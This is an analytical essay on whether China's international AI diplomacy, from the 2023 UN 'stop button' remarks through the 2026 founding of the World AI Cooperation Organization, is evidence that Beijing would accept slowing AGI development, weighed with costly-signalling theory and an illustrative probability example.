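# China's international AI diplomacy as evidence on whether it would slow AGI

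## What would count as evidence that China is willing to slow AGI

Since 2023, China's government has published proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) worldwide, signed declarations on AI risk, sponsored resolutions at the United Nations, founded an intergovernmental organization in Shanghai and agreed on statements about AI with two American presidents. Several of these documents concern the danger that people might lose control of very capable systems. Some analysts read them as a sign that Beijing would accept a slower path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), while others see a bid for influence, markets and a place in international negotiations.

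The disagreement matters because "China will not stop" is a common argument against slowing AI in the United States. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, ruled out a moratorium, saying the country would "lose our edge to China", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks AI development should slow but opposes an American pause unless China joins. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he called the chances of China joining a global pause "very low" and added, "but we should try".

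The argument also circulates outside Washington. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the user DMMF complained that in nearly every conversation about pausing AI research, someone replied that China would build AGI instead, and nobody seriously challenged this. AI governance researchers Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that American AI companies often use the same claim to lobby against stronger oversight. The argument loses most of its force if Beijing would slow alongside Washington, but if it would not, an American slowdown would let China gain on the United States and improve safety less than its supporters hope.

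AGI means AI that matches humans across the full range of cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. Loss of control (失控) means AI systems acting in ways that humans can no longer direct or stop. Slowing means deliberately holding back the development of more capable AI, not regulating how people use it.

### Four things "willing to slow" can mean

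People use "restraint" to describe four different policies, and much of the confusion about China comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another. A government might slow AGI development for its own reasons, whatever its rivals do. It might slow down only if its rivals do the same and each side can check the other. It might agree to ban particular uses of AI, such as weapons that kill without a human decision. Or it might impose safety rules on AI systems without slowing development.

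Amodei's forecast distinguishes between China slowing alone and a reciprocal slowdown. He called a joint pause very unlikely. He thought it more realistic that democracies would constrain China through export and security controls while China limited its own AI because the technology threatens the Communist Party. If the Party does have this fear, it could hold back its own laboratories and still refuse to let foreign inspectors near a data center. Evidence of the fear would therefore support the view that China would slow alone, but it would be almost no evidence that China would join a reciprocal slowdown, which depends on verification.

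Refusals are also easy to over-interpret. In the September 2026 essay where he first called for a slowdown, Amodei also asked Washington to stop selling powerful AI chips to China. China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological ...", as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. This is decent evidence that Beijing rejects a slowdown designed to preserve an American lead, but much weaker evidence about how it would answer an offer on equal terms.

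A promise to restrict how AI is used does not restrict its development. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a collection of official statements compiled by MIRI, a Californian research institute that wants a halt to superintelligence, includes a Chinese call to "ensure that autonomous machine killing does not occur". China could fully honor that promise and still train larger models. The same passage includes a call for mankind to keep the ability to press a "stop button" at critical moments. Taken literally, this might imply a slowdown, since nobody yet knows how to guarantee such a button on a superintelligent system and a cautious government might wait until someone does. But that conclusion is the reader's inference and is not in the passage.

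China's safety rules are its most substantial evidence, but they don't by themselves show that it is willing to slow AGI. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, identified three sets of rules as the country's most concrete: the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, the 2022 rules on synthetic media and the 2023 draft rules on generative AI. Information control was a central goal of all three, and a company can obey rules of this kind while still training the most capable model it can afford. Some influential Chinese experts want regulation that allows this. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, told a Hong Kong forum in December 2026 that regulation should make AI trustworthy without holding the technology back. "Development is paramount," Gao said, according to Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*.

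Showing that China is not racing toward AGI doesn't settle much either. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that it isn't, because most influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, the top leaders had not made it a national target, and the state was putting its effort into spreading AI through the economy. That may have been true when they wrote. But a government that thinks AGI is far off gives up nothing by endorsing caution about it, and may think differently once AGI looks close.

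### Cheap talk and costly signals

Diplomatic statements are hard to interpret because a government that stands to gain from sounding cautious will do so whether or not it means it. Scholars of international relations call statements that require no sacrifice "cheap talk". Such statements can be sincere, but listeners have no way to tell.

The standard remedy in the theory is a costly signal, an act that a government without the stated intention would be unlikely to take. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways of sending one. Leaders can tie their hands by making a commitment so publicly that breaking it would hurt them later, or they can sink costs by spending resources up front, as a state does when it mobilizes troops. In Fearon's game model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, meaning they never send one and then back down when challenged.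 Fearon noted as a puzzle that real governments don't always behave as this logic predicts.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two types to the scheme, based on when the sender bears the cost and whether it depends on keeping the promise. Installment costs fall in the future regardless of what the sender does, like the upkeep of a military base abroad. Reducible costs fall now, but the sender can recover them by following through. In Quek's experiments, people found low-cost signals no more credible than free ones when the signals relied on sunk costs, tied hands or installments, and credibility jumped only when the cost was high. Reducible costs increased credibility even when they were low.

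Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Their examples of sunk costs include licensing requirements for algorithms and large investments in testing facilities. Their examples of installment costs include sustained verification of AI systems and tools that track AI chip use in data centers. Any reciprocal slowdown would probably need both. They class work on more interpretable models as a reducible cost, and policy statements, votes in multilateral bodies and public commitments to test models as tying hands.

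Statements and votes make up most of China's AI diplomacy, so a loose reading of that last category would include nearly all of it. A public promise constrains a government only if somebody will punish it for breaking the promise. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States could reassure its rivals about powerful AI, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that American voters would penalize a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. A domestic penalty seems even less likely in China, where the Party controls the press and no electorate can remove it. Beijing courts developing countries and might not want them to see it as untrustworthy, but this matters only if the promise is definite enough for outsiders to notice when China breaks it.

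*Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) adds that a signal's credibility depends on how much sending it would harm a dishonest sender, not on how much it would harm an honest one. A state-funded center for testing AI models might be expensive, but a government bent on reaching AGI first would also want to know whether its models work, so the expense reveals little. Admitting foreign inspectors to data centers would be stronger evidence, because a government that meant to hold back could tolerate them with some discomfort, while one that planned to cheat would run a serious risk of exposure.

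Yoder thinks that reassuring a rival is generally harder than convincing it of one's resolve to fight, and two of the reasons fit China closely. First, rising powers have an incentive to hide incompatible goals while others can still constrain them, so cooperation today may not predict behavior after the balance of power shifts. Second, observers often cannot tell which issue motivated an action. For example, a rule that delays a chatbot's release might reflect worry about catastrophic risk or about what the chatbot will say about the Party.

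Skeptics turn the first of these points into a direct charge. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank, writes that "slowing everyone else down, while China tries to speed up, is its net advantage." A commenter in the thread that DMMF began similarly argued that China was so far behind that professing restraint was "completely costless", and that if it ever drew close to AGI it would start promising to lead the world there instead. Insincerity would therefore explain Chinese statements about as well as sincerity does, which makes them weak evidence, though it doesn't show that they are insincere. The charge is also somewhat dated. By 2026 the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk to 2.7 percent on the Stanford AI Index, a figure that Qi (2026) cites in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in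 the Party-run newspaper Global Times. With the gap that small, China has more to lose from a slowdown, so a firm commitment now would be stronger evidence than the same commitment in 2023.

Even a very good signal becomes less reliable over time. Patell and Guest point out that the usual models treat a state's intentions as fixed, though in practice officials change and so do their aims, especially as great power comes within reach. Their point is about the United States, but it applies equally to a Chinese leadership that sincerely favored caution when AGI seemed decades away.

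### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows how far apart the two kinds of evidence can be. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

An observer might start by putting the chance that China's leadership would accept a reciprocal slowdown at 20%, so that it is willing in 20 of 100 possible cases and unwilling in 80. Beijing then issues a statement calling for humans to stay in control of AI. In this example, a willing government would issue it with probability 0.95 and an unwilling one with probability 0.90, because it sounds responsible and requires no concessions. The statement would therefore be issued in 19 of the willing cases and 72 of the unwilling ones. The leadership is willing in 19 of those 91 cases, or about 21%, so the statement barely changes the observer's estimate.

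Suppose instead that Beijing makes a major concession, such as opening its largest data centers to inspection. Assume a willing government would do this with probability 0.40 and an unwilling one with probability 0.05. Then 8 of the 20 willing Chinas and 4 of the 80 unwilling ones would make the concession, so seeing it raises the chance that China is willing to about 67%. The same method works when China does not make the statement or the concession.

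| What Beijing does | Probability if willing | Probability if unwilling | Chance of willingness afterwards (from 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the statement | 0.95 | 0.90 | 21% |
| Declines to make the statement | 0.05 | 0.10 | 11% |
| Takes the costly step | 0.40 | 0.05 | 67% |
| Does not take the costly step | 0.60 | 0.95 | 14% |

When China makes a statement that nearly every government would make, we learn little. Its failure to make one is fairly informative, so a refusal to sign may deserve more attention than a signature. Ten such statements, even if independent, would raise the chance that China is willing to slow AGI from 20% to only about 30%. Chinese diplomatic texts reuse one another's phrases, so they are far from independent and the true gain would be smaller.

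All of this depends on the second probability, the one for the unwilling government. Most disputes about China's record are about that number, though the people arguing seldom say so.

### Questions to put to each document

Three questions follow for every initiative, declaration and agreement in the record:

1. What does it bind China to?
2. What does it cost China?
3. Would a government with no intention of slowing have done the same?

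The third question matters most, and the other two mainly help to answer it. A government unwilling to slow AGI would happily sign a text that doesn't bind it and requires no sacrifice. Even if the answer to all three questions is no, the leadership could still have meant what it said.

It also matters who is speaking. *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (The China Project, 2017) quotes the China scholar Alice Miller's rule that the authority of an official comment depends on "the place of the issuer in the institutional hierarchy". The top Party leadership can commit the whole state. The foreign ministry conducts much of the diplomacy but does not run China's AI industry. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* reports that the ministry's Department of Arms Control coordinates its AI work. Scholars with government connections, such as the former vice foreign minister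 Fu Ying and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, can explore ideas that officials avoid, but their statements do not bind anyone. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that even the AI safety association they help lead had an unclear relationship with the government, despite credible claims of official support.

Two Chinese commentators responded to the American slowdown debate in September 2026. Qi reported that Ma Jihua, a telecom industry expert, told the Global Times that "No company will actually slow down". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, warned against fear-mongering and "vicious competition" and neither accepted nor refused a slowdown. Ma's remark is much clearer, but only Guo was speaking for the government.

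## 2023 and 2024: the first initiative, Bletchley, the UN resolution and the nuclear statement

China's best-known sentence on AI risk comes from the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, on 18 July 2023. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, called for testing AI systems throughout their life cycle so that people could press a "stop button" at critical moments. The Security Council's English record has "pause button", but Zhang spoke in Chinese, and the Chinese record, the UN Security Council's *维护国际和平与安全* (2023), has 停止键, which means "stop button". China's own English text, reproduced in AGORA's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023), also has "stop".

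Either way, a stop button is a feature of a system that somebody has already built. Zhang came closest to calling for restraint in development a sentence later, when he told leading technology companies to "avoid developing or using risky technologies that may have serious negative consequences". Most leading companies were American at the time, so Chinese firms had less to lose from this advice.

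Zhang made these remarks under the heading of "safety and controllability" (安全可控). "Controllable" is a recurring term in Chinese AI policy that can mean political control, cybersecurity, reliance on domestic technology or human control of the system. Zhang plainly meant human control, because he went on to call for preventing "risks beyond human control". In the same speech he accused developed countries of maliciously obstructing other countries' technology and promised China would "continue to prioritize development". MIRI's compilation of hopeful statements includes the button remark but neither of these passages.

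The remarks were not binding, and China gave up nothing by making them. The other speeches that day offer a rough comparison for judging whether an unwilling government would have made them. Mozambique went further than China, calling for a treaty if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk. The American representative talked about misuse, human rights and military AI but did not raise loss of control. Russia's representative called the link between AI and threats to peace somewhat contrived and opposed any supranational oversight body. Since not every government was making such statements, Zhang's remarks are slightly better evidence than a pure formality would be, and they show that Chinese diplomats were willing to name the problem.

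### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi Jinping announced China's first worldwide proposal on AI on 18 October 2023, at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road infrastructure program, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). China then sent the proposal to the UN Secretary-General, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). Xi's backing gives the proposal much more authority than an ambassador's speech.

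The full text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) is a list of suggestions to all countries. One sentence, which also covers explainability and accurate data, says research and development organizations should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It does not say what a developer should do if it cannot meet that requirement. An instruction to halt in that case would have been a real endorsement of slowing, even if unenforceable.

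Other clauses work against a slowdown. Under one, all countries have "equal rights to develop and use AI" and AI technologies should be public "under open-source terms". Another opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development and the disruption of the supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures". This is a complaint about American chip controls, which Washington had tightened the day before Xi's speech.

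Equal rights are compatible with an equal limit, because countries that all have the right to build something can all agree not to build it. But the clauses rule out any arrangement in which some countries keep building while others stop. Open-source release is harder to reconcile with slowing AGI, because no government can recall a model once a developer has published it.

The Initiative also supports "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI", which is more than Russia would accept in July. Some Chinese policymakers have advocated a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but the Initiative contains nothing on inspection. It calls for decisions by consensus, which would let any government block a limit it disliked. It also calls for a "gradual approach", but this refers to how governments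 should make rules, not to the pace of AI development.

A government racing toward AGI without access to the best chips would have had good reasons to publish all of this. The Initiative is therefore very weak evidence that China would be willing to slow down, although its support for a UN institution gives other governments a stated position to hold Beijing to.

### Bletchley

The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, on 1 and 2 November 2023, produced the first text on advanced AI that both China and the United States endorsed. Of the texts both countries have endorsed, it is also the strongest on risk. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the participants recognized a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, including through "unintended issues of control relating to alignment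 with human intent".

The British government lists 28 countries and the European Union as signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. MIRI's figure of thirty countries is right only if the EU counts as a country.

In the Bletchley Declaration, the participants resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own risk-based policies, while recognizing that national approaches might differ. The declaration isn't legally binding and doesn't limit what anyone may train. The United States also endorsed it and didn't slow down, so a government could sign it without being willing to slow down.

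Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, represented China. According to the South China Morning Post, Wu called for making AI technologies public on open-source terms, repeating the Initiative's language almost word for word. Wu also said that all nations had the right to develop AI. In comments to Henshall (2023) for *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, took this as a reference to the chip controls.

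The invitation caused a row in Britain. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, asked Rishi Sunak to withdraw it, arguing that no reasonable person would expect China to keep to anything agreed at the summit, as The Independent reported. Sunak answered that a serious AI strategy had to try to engage all the leading AI powers. In an awkward compromise, Britain left China off its list of "like-minded" participants at the second day's ministerial meeting. China was also missing from the official photograph, but Beijing said afterwards that Wu had attended, as The Japan Times (2023) reported. Accepting this treatment was a small diplomatic concession, and in return China got a place among the leading AI powers, which it wanted anyway.

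Drexel offered two explanations for Chinese interest in AI safety at the time. Officials might really be worried, or talking about safety might at least buy China time to develop its own AI. He also suggested that if chip controls made keeping up look hopeless, Beijing might push for strict international rules to hold back the United States. That motive would be self-interested, but it could produce a genuine offer of a reciprocal slowdown. It would also tend to disappear as China caught up.

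### What China signed later, and what it declined

At the next summit, the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU endorsed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China is not listed among them, probably by choice, since CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* reports that the organizers had invited it to the ministerial meeting. The law firm Freshfields describes the statement's main commitment as an ambition to develop shared thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks, such as an ability to evade human oversight. This comes closer to slowing AI development than anything in the Bletchley text, because a later rule could require developers to stop at such a threshold.

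China was back among the signatories in Paris in February 2025. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) reports that 58 countries endorsed a statement supporting wider access to AI and opposing market concentration, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. China and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, which Fortune (2026) describes as nonbinding and centred on inclusive development. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it.

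A separate series of conferences covers Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). China endorsed the first outcome document, at The Hague in 2023, which DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* calls a modest "call to action". The second conference, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more detailed "Blueprint for Action". It had 61 endorsers, but 30 attending countries, including China, did not endorse it, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit*. Neither China nor the United States endorsed the third document, from A Coruña in Spain in February 2026 (RSIS, 2026).

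| Text | Subject | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | General call on military AI | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Risks of advanced AI, shared research | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Shared risk thresholds | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | Detailed military blueprint, with a nuclear clause | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
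| Paris, February 2025 | Open and inclusive AI | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | Military AI | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Inclusive development | Endorsed | Endorsed |

China's refusals are more informative than its signatures. It endorsed general texts and texts about access, but in 2024 it declined two that were more specific about limits. It may have grown tired of agreements organized by American allies, though it had signed at the 2023 conferences hosted by Britain and the Netherlands. Seven texts are too few to establish a pattern, and a government can reject a long document over one paragraph. Still, China's refusal to sign the threshold statement in Seoul should have reduced confidence that its Bletchley signature showed a willingness to slow down.

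### Two resolutions at the General Assembly

China and the United States each led a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024, and each co-sponsored the other's. The Assembly adopted both without a vote. They are non-binding and cover only non-military AI.

The American resolution came first, on 21 March, with more than 120 co-sponsors. It promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. The Chinese resolution followed on 1 July, with more than 140. It is about capacity-building, which means helping developing countries obtain and use AI through training, infrastructure and access to models. It also calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", which restates China's objection to technology restrictions more gently. Fu Cong, who had succeeded Zhang as ambassador, made the point more bluntly in December, when he told the Security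 Council that AI was not "a cake for a small group of people" (Zhang, 2024, *AI is not a cake for a small group of people*).

The resolution's support for spreading AI is almost no evidence of whether China would slow AGI. Governments could freeze the training of more capable models and still share the existing ones with everybody, and some people who favor a slowdown would like that. But capacity-building includes data centers and technical skills, and as more countries gain both, any later agreement would have to include more countries. If the resolution has any effect on slowing AGI, it therefore makes it slightly harder.

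China's co-sponsorship of the American resolution is more revealing. The resolution calls on states to refrain from or stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law, yet Chinese police make wide use of AI surveillance. Sihao Huang, an Oxford researcher whom Henshall interviewed, said China's work in this area was perhaps somewhat counter to the values it signs up to in international agreements. Since China endorsed a nonbinding text that conflicts with its current practice, its endorsement of a nonbinding text on loss of control is poor evidence of what it will do in the future.

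### The Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons

The first official US–China talks devoted to AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Biden and Xi had agreed on them the previous November. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese protested against American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no second round. In July, China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Drexel had described American diplomats complaining that Beijing does this, subordinating shared problems to its wider contest with Washington.

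Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's published account, both leaders affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official account made the same point. The American account added that both countries should develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". In the Initiative a year earlier, Beijing had asked for a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI, so at least part of the wording came from China.

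This arguably set a precedent. Xi agreed to it personally, and no one in China has more authority to commit the state. It also marked a change of position. The REAIM blueprint that China had declined two months earlier contained a clause on human control over nuclear weapons, as Fortune (2024) reported, and GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* recalled that the White House had already disclosed a Chinese refusal to make such a commitment. Beijing seems to have been willing to agree with a US president on something it would not accept at a conference, which is relevant to how a slowdown might be negotiated. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had argued after Bletchley that rivals can cooperate on narrow common interests without good relations, as Washington and Moscow did when they backed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

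There is a stronger case that the statement required no concession from either side. The United States had already made human control of nuclear decisions its policy in 2022. There is no sign that China planned to hand the decision to a machine, and the Party guards its command of the armed forces so closely that it would be unlikely to try. The presidents' sentence is also narrower than the clause in the blueprint, which covered "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. Under the presidents' wording, both militaries can still use AI for early warning, for choosing targets and for advising the person who decides, even though bad advice under time pressure may be a more likely way for AI to contribute to a nuclear war than a machine making the decision. Neither government defined human control or offered a way to verify it, and Biden had two months left in office.

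Even on the generous reading, the statement restricts only one use of AI, not its development. It is good evidence that Xi would agree with an American president to forbid something he did not want to do. The two governments reached a further understanding on military AI in 2026. Neither agreement shows whether China would give up something it wants.

### Would the Party avoid AGI for its own sake?

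The physicist Max Tegmark thinks diplomatic texts are the wrong place to look for evidence of whether China would slow AGI. He is president of the Future of Life Institute, which organized a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on advanced AI. He argues that nobody knows how to control AGI, so whoever builds it will lose control, and that the Communist Party values control above everything else. He told CNBC in 2024, in a report reprinted in Newsio's *China’s AI balancing act*, that Beijing would have reason not to build AGI even without an American rival, because its leaders "want to be in control". Tegmark expects China and the United States to restrain their own companies to protect themselves, and then to press the rest of the world to join a moratorium.

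Tegmark's evidence for how Chinese leaders think is a story he heard from Elon Musk. At a high-level meeting in early 2023, Musk is supposed to have told Chinese officials that if someone built AGI, the superintelligence, not the Party, would run China. Tegmark says this drew "a very strong reaction" and that China produced its first AI regulations less than a month later.

Musk may well have said it, as he gave a similar account himself in July 2023. But the claim about its effect doesn't fit the dates. Musk visited China from 30 May to 1 June 2023. China's internet regulator had published its draft rules on generative AI on 11 April, seven weeks before he arrived, and issued the final version on 13 July, six weeks after he left. China also already had AI rules in force, covering recommendation algorithms and synthetic media.

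The content of the rules is stronger evidence against the story than the dates are. The regulator loosened the rules between the draft and the final version, and it exempted companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. If Musk had frightened the leadership about superintelligence, one would expect stricter rules that also covered unreleased systems, because a laboratory could lose control of a system long before selling it.

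Tegmark's argument could stand without the anecdote, but only if Chinese leaders believe that AGI would escape their control. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told CNBC that she would not count on that. She said similar predictions that the internet would threaten Party rule had all proved false. She expects China to "attempt to dominate AGI" while building a regulatory apparatus to limit what it may do at home. If Chinese leaders expect to keep control of AGI, they have no selfish reason to avoid it and the usual reasons to want it first.

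The internet comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Party tamed the internet by controlling the companies and people who ran it, and this method fails if the people running a system can't direct it either. But predicting Chinese policy depends on what China's leaders believe, even if they are mistaken, and the documents of 2023 and 2024 fit Schaefer's account of those beliefs fairly well. Zhang's stop button and the Initiative's requirement that developers keep AI under human control both presuppose that control is achievable. Leaders who shared Tegmark's view would have had reason to restrict their own laboratories whatever Washington did, unless they thought AGI was too distant to matter.

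## 2025 to July 2026: a safety association, an action plan and a new organization in Shanghai

In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top body, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that disorderly competition between countries over AI would be a "gray rhino", meaning a large and obvious danger that people neglect. This came close to criticizing the AI race itself, and Ding far outranked the officials who had spoken for China at Bletchley and the Security Council. But he also compared safety to the brakes of a car, which a driver has to trust before pressing the accelerator. His warning about competition would suit a government open to a reciprocal slowdown, but the comparison with brakes would suit one that intends to develop AI quickly.

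### A safety association that does not test models

The following month a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at a side event of the Paris summit. They presented it as China's version of the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had announced at Bletchley. Some accounts wrongly date the launch to June 2025, when the Carnegie Endowment published the first detailed study of the association.

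*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents. It describes CnAISDA as a coalition of existing institutions. CnAISDA's members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies linked to the industry ministry. Its leading figures are Andrew Yao, Fu Ying and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises the State Council, China's cabinet.

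The British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff, and it tests companies' models for dangerous abilities. When Singer and colleagues wrote, CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and it did not test models for the state. Several of its members do test models, some for answers that would embarrass the government and others for the ability to help someone make dangerous chemicals.

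Singer and colleagues conclude that officials probably back CnAISDA mainly because they want to take part in global discussions. The association's own materials support this conclusion. Its website seemed to exist only in English. Its English name puts safety before development, and its Chinese name reverses the order. The proposals it circulated in Paris also differ slightly between the two languages. The English text calls for "early warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks". The Chinese text asks for early warning about such systems but omits the thresholds, the part that could one day oblige a developer to stop.

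In both languages, the same proposals call for the means to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. This goes further than anything in the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. But it concerns models that already exist, and the association cannot commit the government to it.

The evidence of sincere concern is strongest for the individuals. At the 2024 World AI Conference (WAIC), the annual event in Shanghai where China announces much of its AI diplomacy, Yao said about advanced AI that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." He said this at home, where it earned him no credit with foreign governments. Xue co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* warning of an irreversible loss of human control. As evidence of concern among the leadership, Singer and colleagues cite a Politburo study session in April 2025, whose official summary mentioned "unprecedented risks and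 challenges" and called for systems of monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

None of this conflicts with their conclusion about the government's motives. A government that only wanted a place in the talks would still benefit from sending sincere people, because foreign scientists would trust them more.

Yao went further in October 2025, when he signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. Other Chinese signatories included Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua. They endorsed a limit on development, which no Chinese government text had done.

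They signed as individuals, however, and Beijing did not adopt their demand. Their signatures show at most that the Party tolerates the position. That tolerance matters somewhat because, as Singer and colleagues note, university presidents in China are generally Party officials. But many American scientists signed too, and nobody took their signatures as a sign of what Washington would do.

### The Action Plan of July 2025

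Singer and colleagues proposed using the WAIC in July 2025 to test whether CnAISDA's ideas were reaching the leadership. They suggested watching how seriously top leaders engaged with the risks of advanced AI there and whether concrete commitments followed.

Premier Li Qiang told the conference that countries urgently needed to agree on how to balance development and security, but he also warned that AI might become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. China published a 13-point plan there, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025).

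| Point | What it covers | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Faster digital infrastructure, worldwide adoption of AI | Growth |
| 2 | Innovation, fewer barriers to technology | Growth |
| 3 | AI in industry, health care, farming and other fields | Growth |
| 4 | Data centers, power and networks, with help for poorer countries | Growth and access |
| 5 | Open-source communities and platforms | Access |
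| 6 | Shared, high-quality data, with privacy protection | Growth |
| 7 | Energy and water efficiency | Environment |
| 8 | Technical standards | Common rules |
| 9 | Early adoption by governments, with regular safety checks | Growth |
| 10 | Risk assessment, testing, emergency response | Safety |
| 11 | The UN as main channel, help for developing countries | Access |
| 12 | Capacity-building | Access |
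| 13 | Dialogue among companies, researchers and officials | Common rules |

Only point 10 is mainly about safety. Other points include smaller safety provisions, such as technical safety guidelines for open-source communities in point 5 and mutual recognition of safety assessments in point 12. None of the 13 points limits AI development, and several would speed it up. Point 2 encourages "bold experimentation and exploration", and point 4 calls for building computing infrastructure faster.

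The plan comes closest to a limit in point 10, which suggests that governments explore "categorized and tiered management approaches". A regulator could use tiers to apply stricter rules to the most capable models, or even to ban some of them. The plan doesn't describe the tiers or indicate that the top one would involve stopping development.

The Action Plan's omissions are stronger evidence against China slowing AGI than its growth clauses are, since almost any government's AI plan would have growth clauses. Five months earlier, experts with official support had written about existential risks and dangerous models, but the plan mentions neither. It also lacks the 2023 Initiative's line about keeping AI under human control, although it mentions "controllability" in general terms. The plan came close to failing the test that Singer and colleagues set. A state that was worried about AGI and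 merely reluctant to bind itself could have kept the stronger language without committing itself to anything.

Domestic policy that summer also emphasized growth. In August 2025 the State Council issued guidelines for "AI Plus", a campaign to spread AI throughout the economy and public services. It aimed for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and AI-enabled devices to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Wu (2025), in *From innovation to deployment*, reads the Action Plan as the international version of this policy, measuring progress by how widely AI is used rather than by laboratory breakthroughs. Wu also finds that the plan's promises to share technology and data lack concrete mechanisms.

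AI Plus could make a slowdown easier for China to accept, because a country that cares mostly about using AI would, in principle, lose less from a freeze on training more capable models. But Wu also describes a cycle in which widespread use produces data and practical experience that improve the technology. If that is right, AI Plus helps Chinese developers move toward more capable systems, whether or not officials in Beijing think of it as a race.

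Chinese policy still addressed loss of control. In September 2025 a national standards committee published a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, voluntary guidance that lists loss of control among the risks of advanced systems.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li's main announcement at the 2025 conference was a proposal for an international AI body in Shanghai. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* presents the body as a counterweight to Western rule-making. Xi took up the proposal at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that November. On 16 July 2026 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, and representatives of other governments signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), 29 countries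 became founding members that day.

The signatories included Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya and most of Southeast Asia, according to an article-by-article analysis of the agreement by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean. More countries signed later, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports 38 founding members by November. The United States is not a member.

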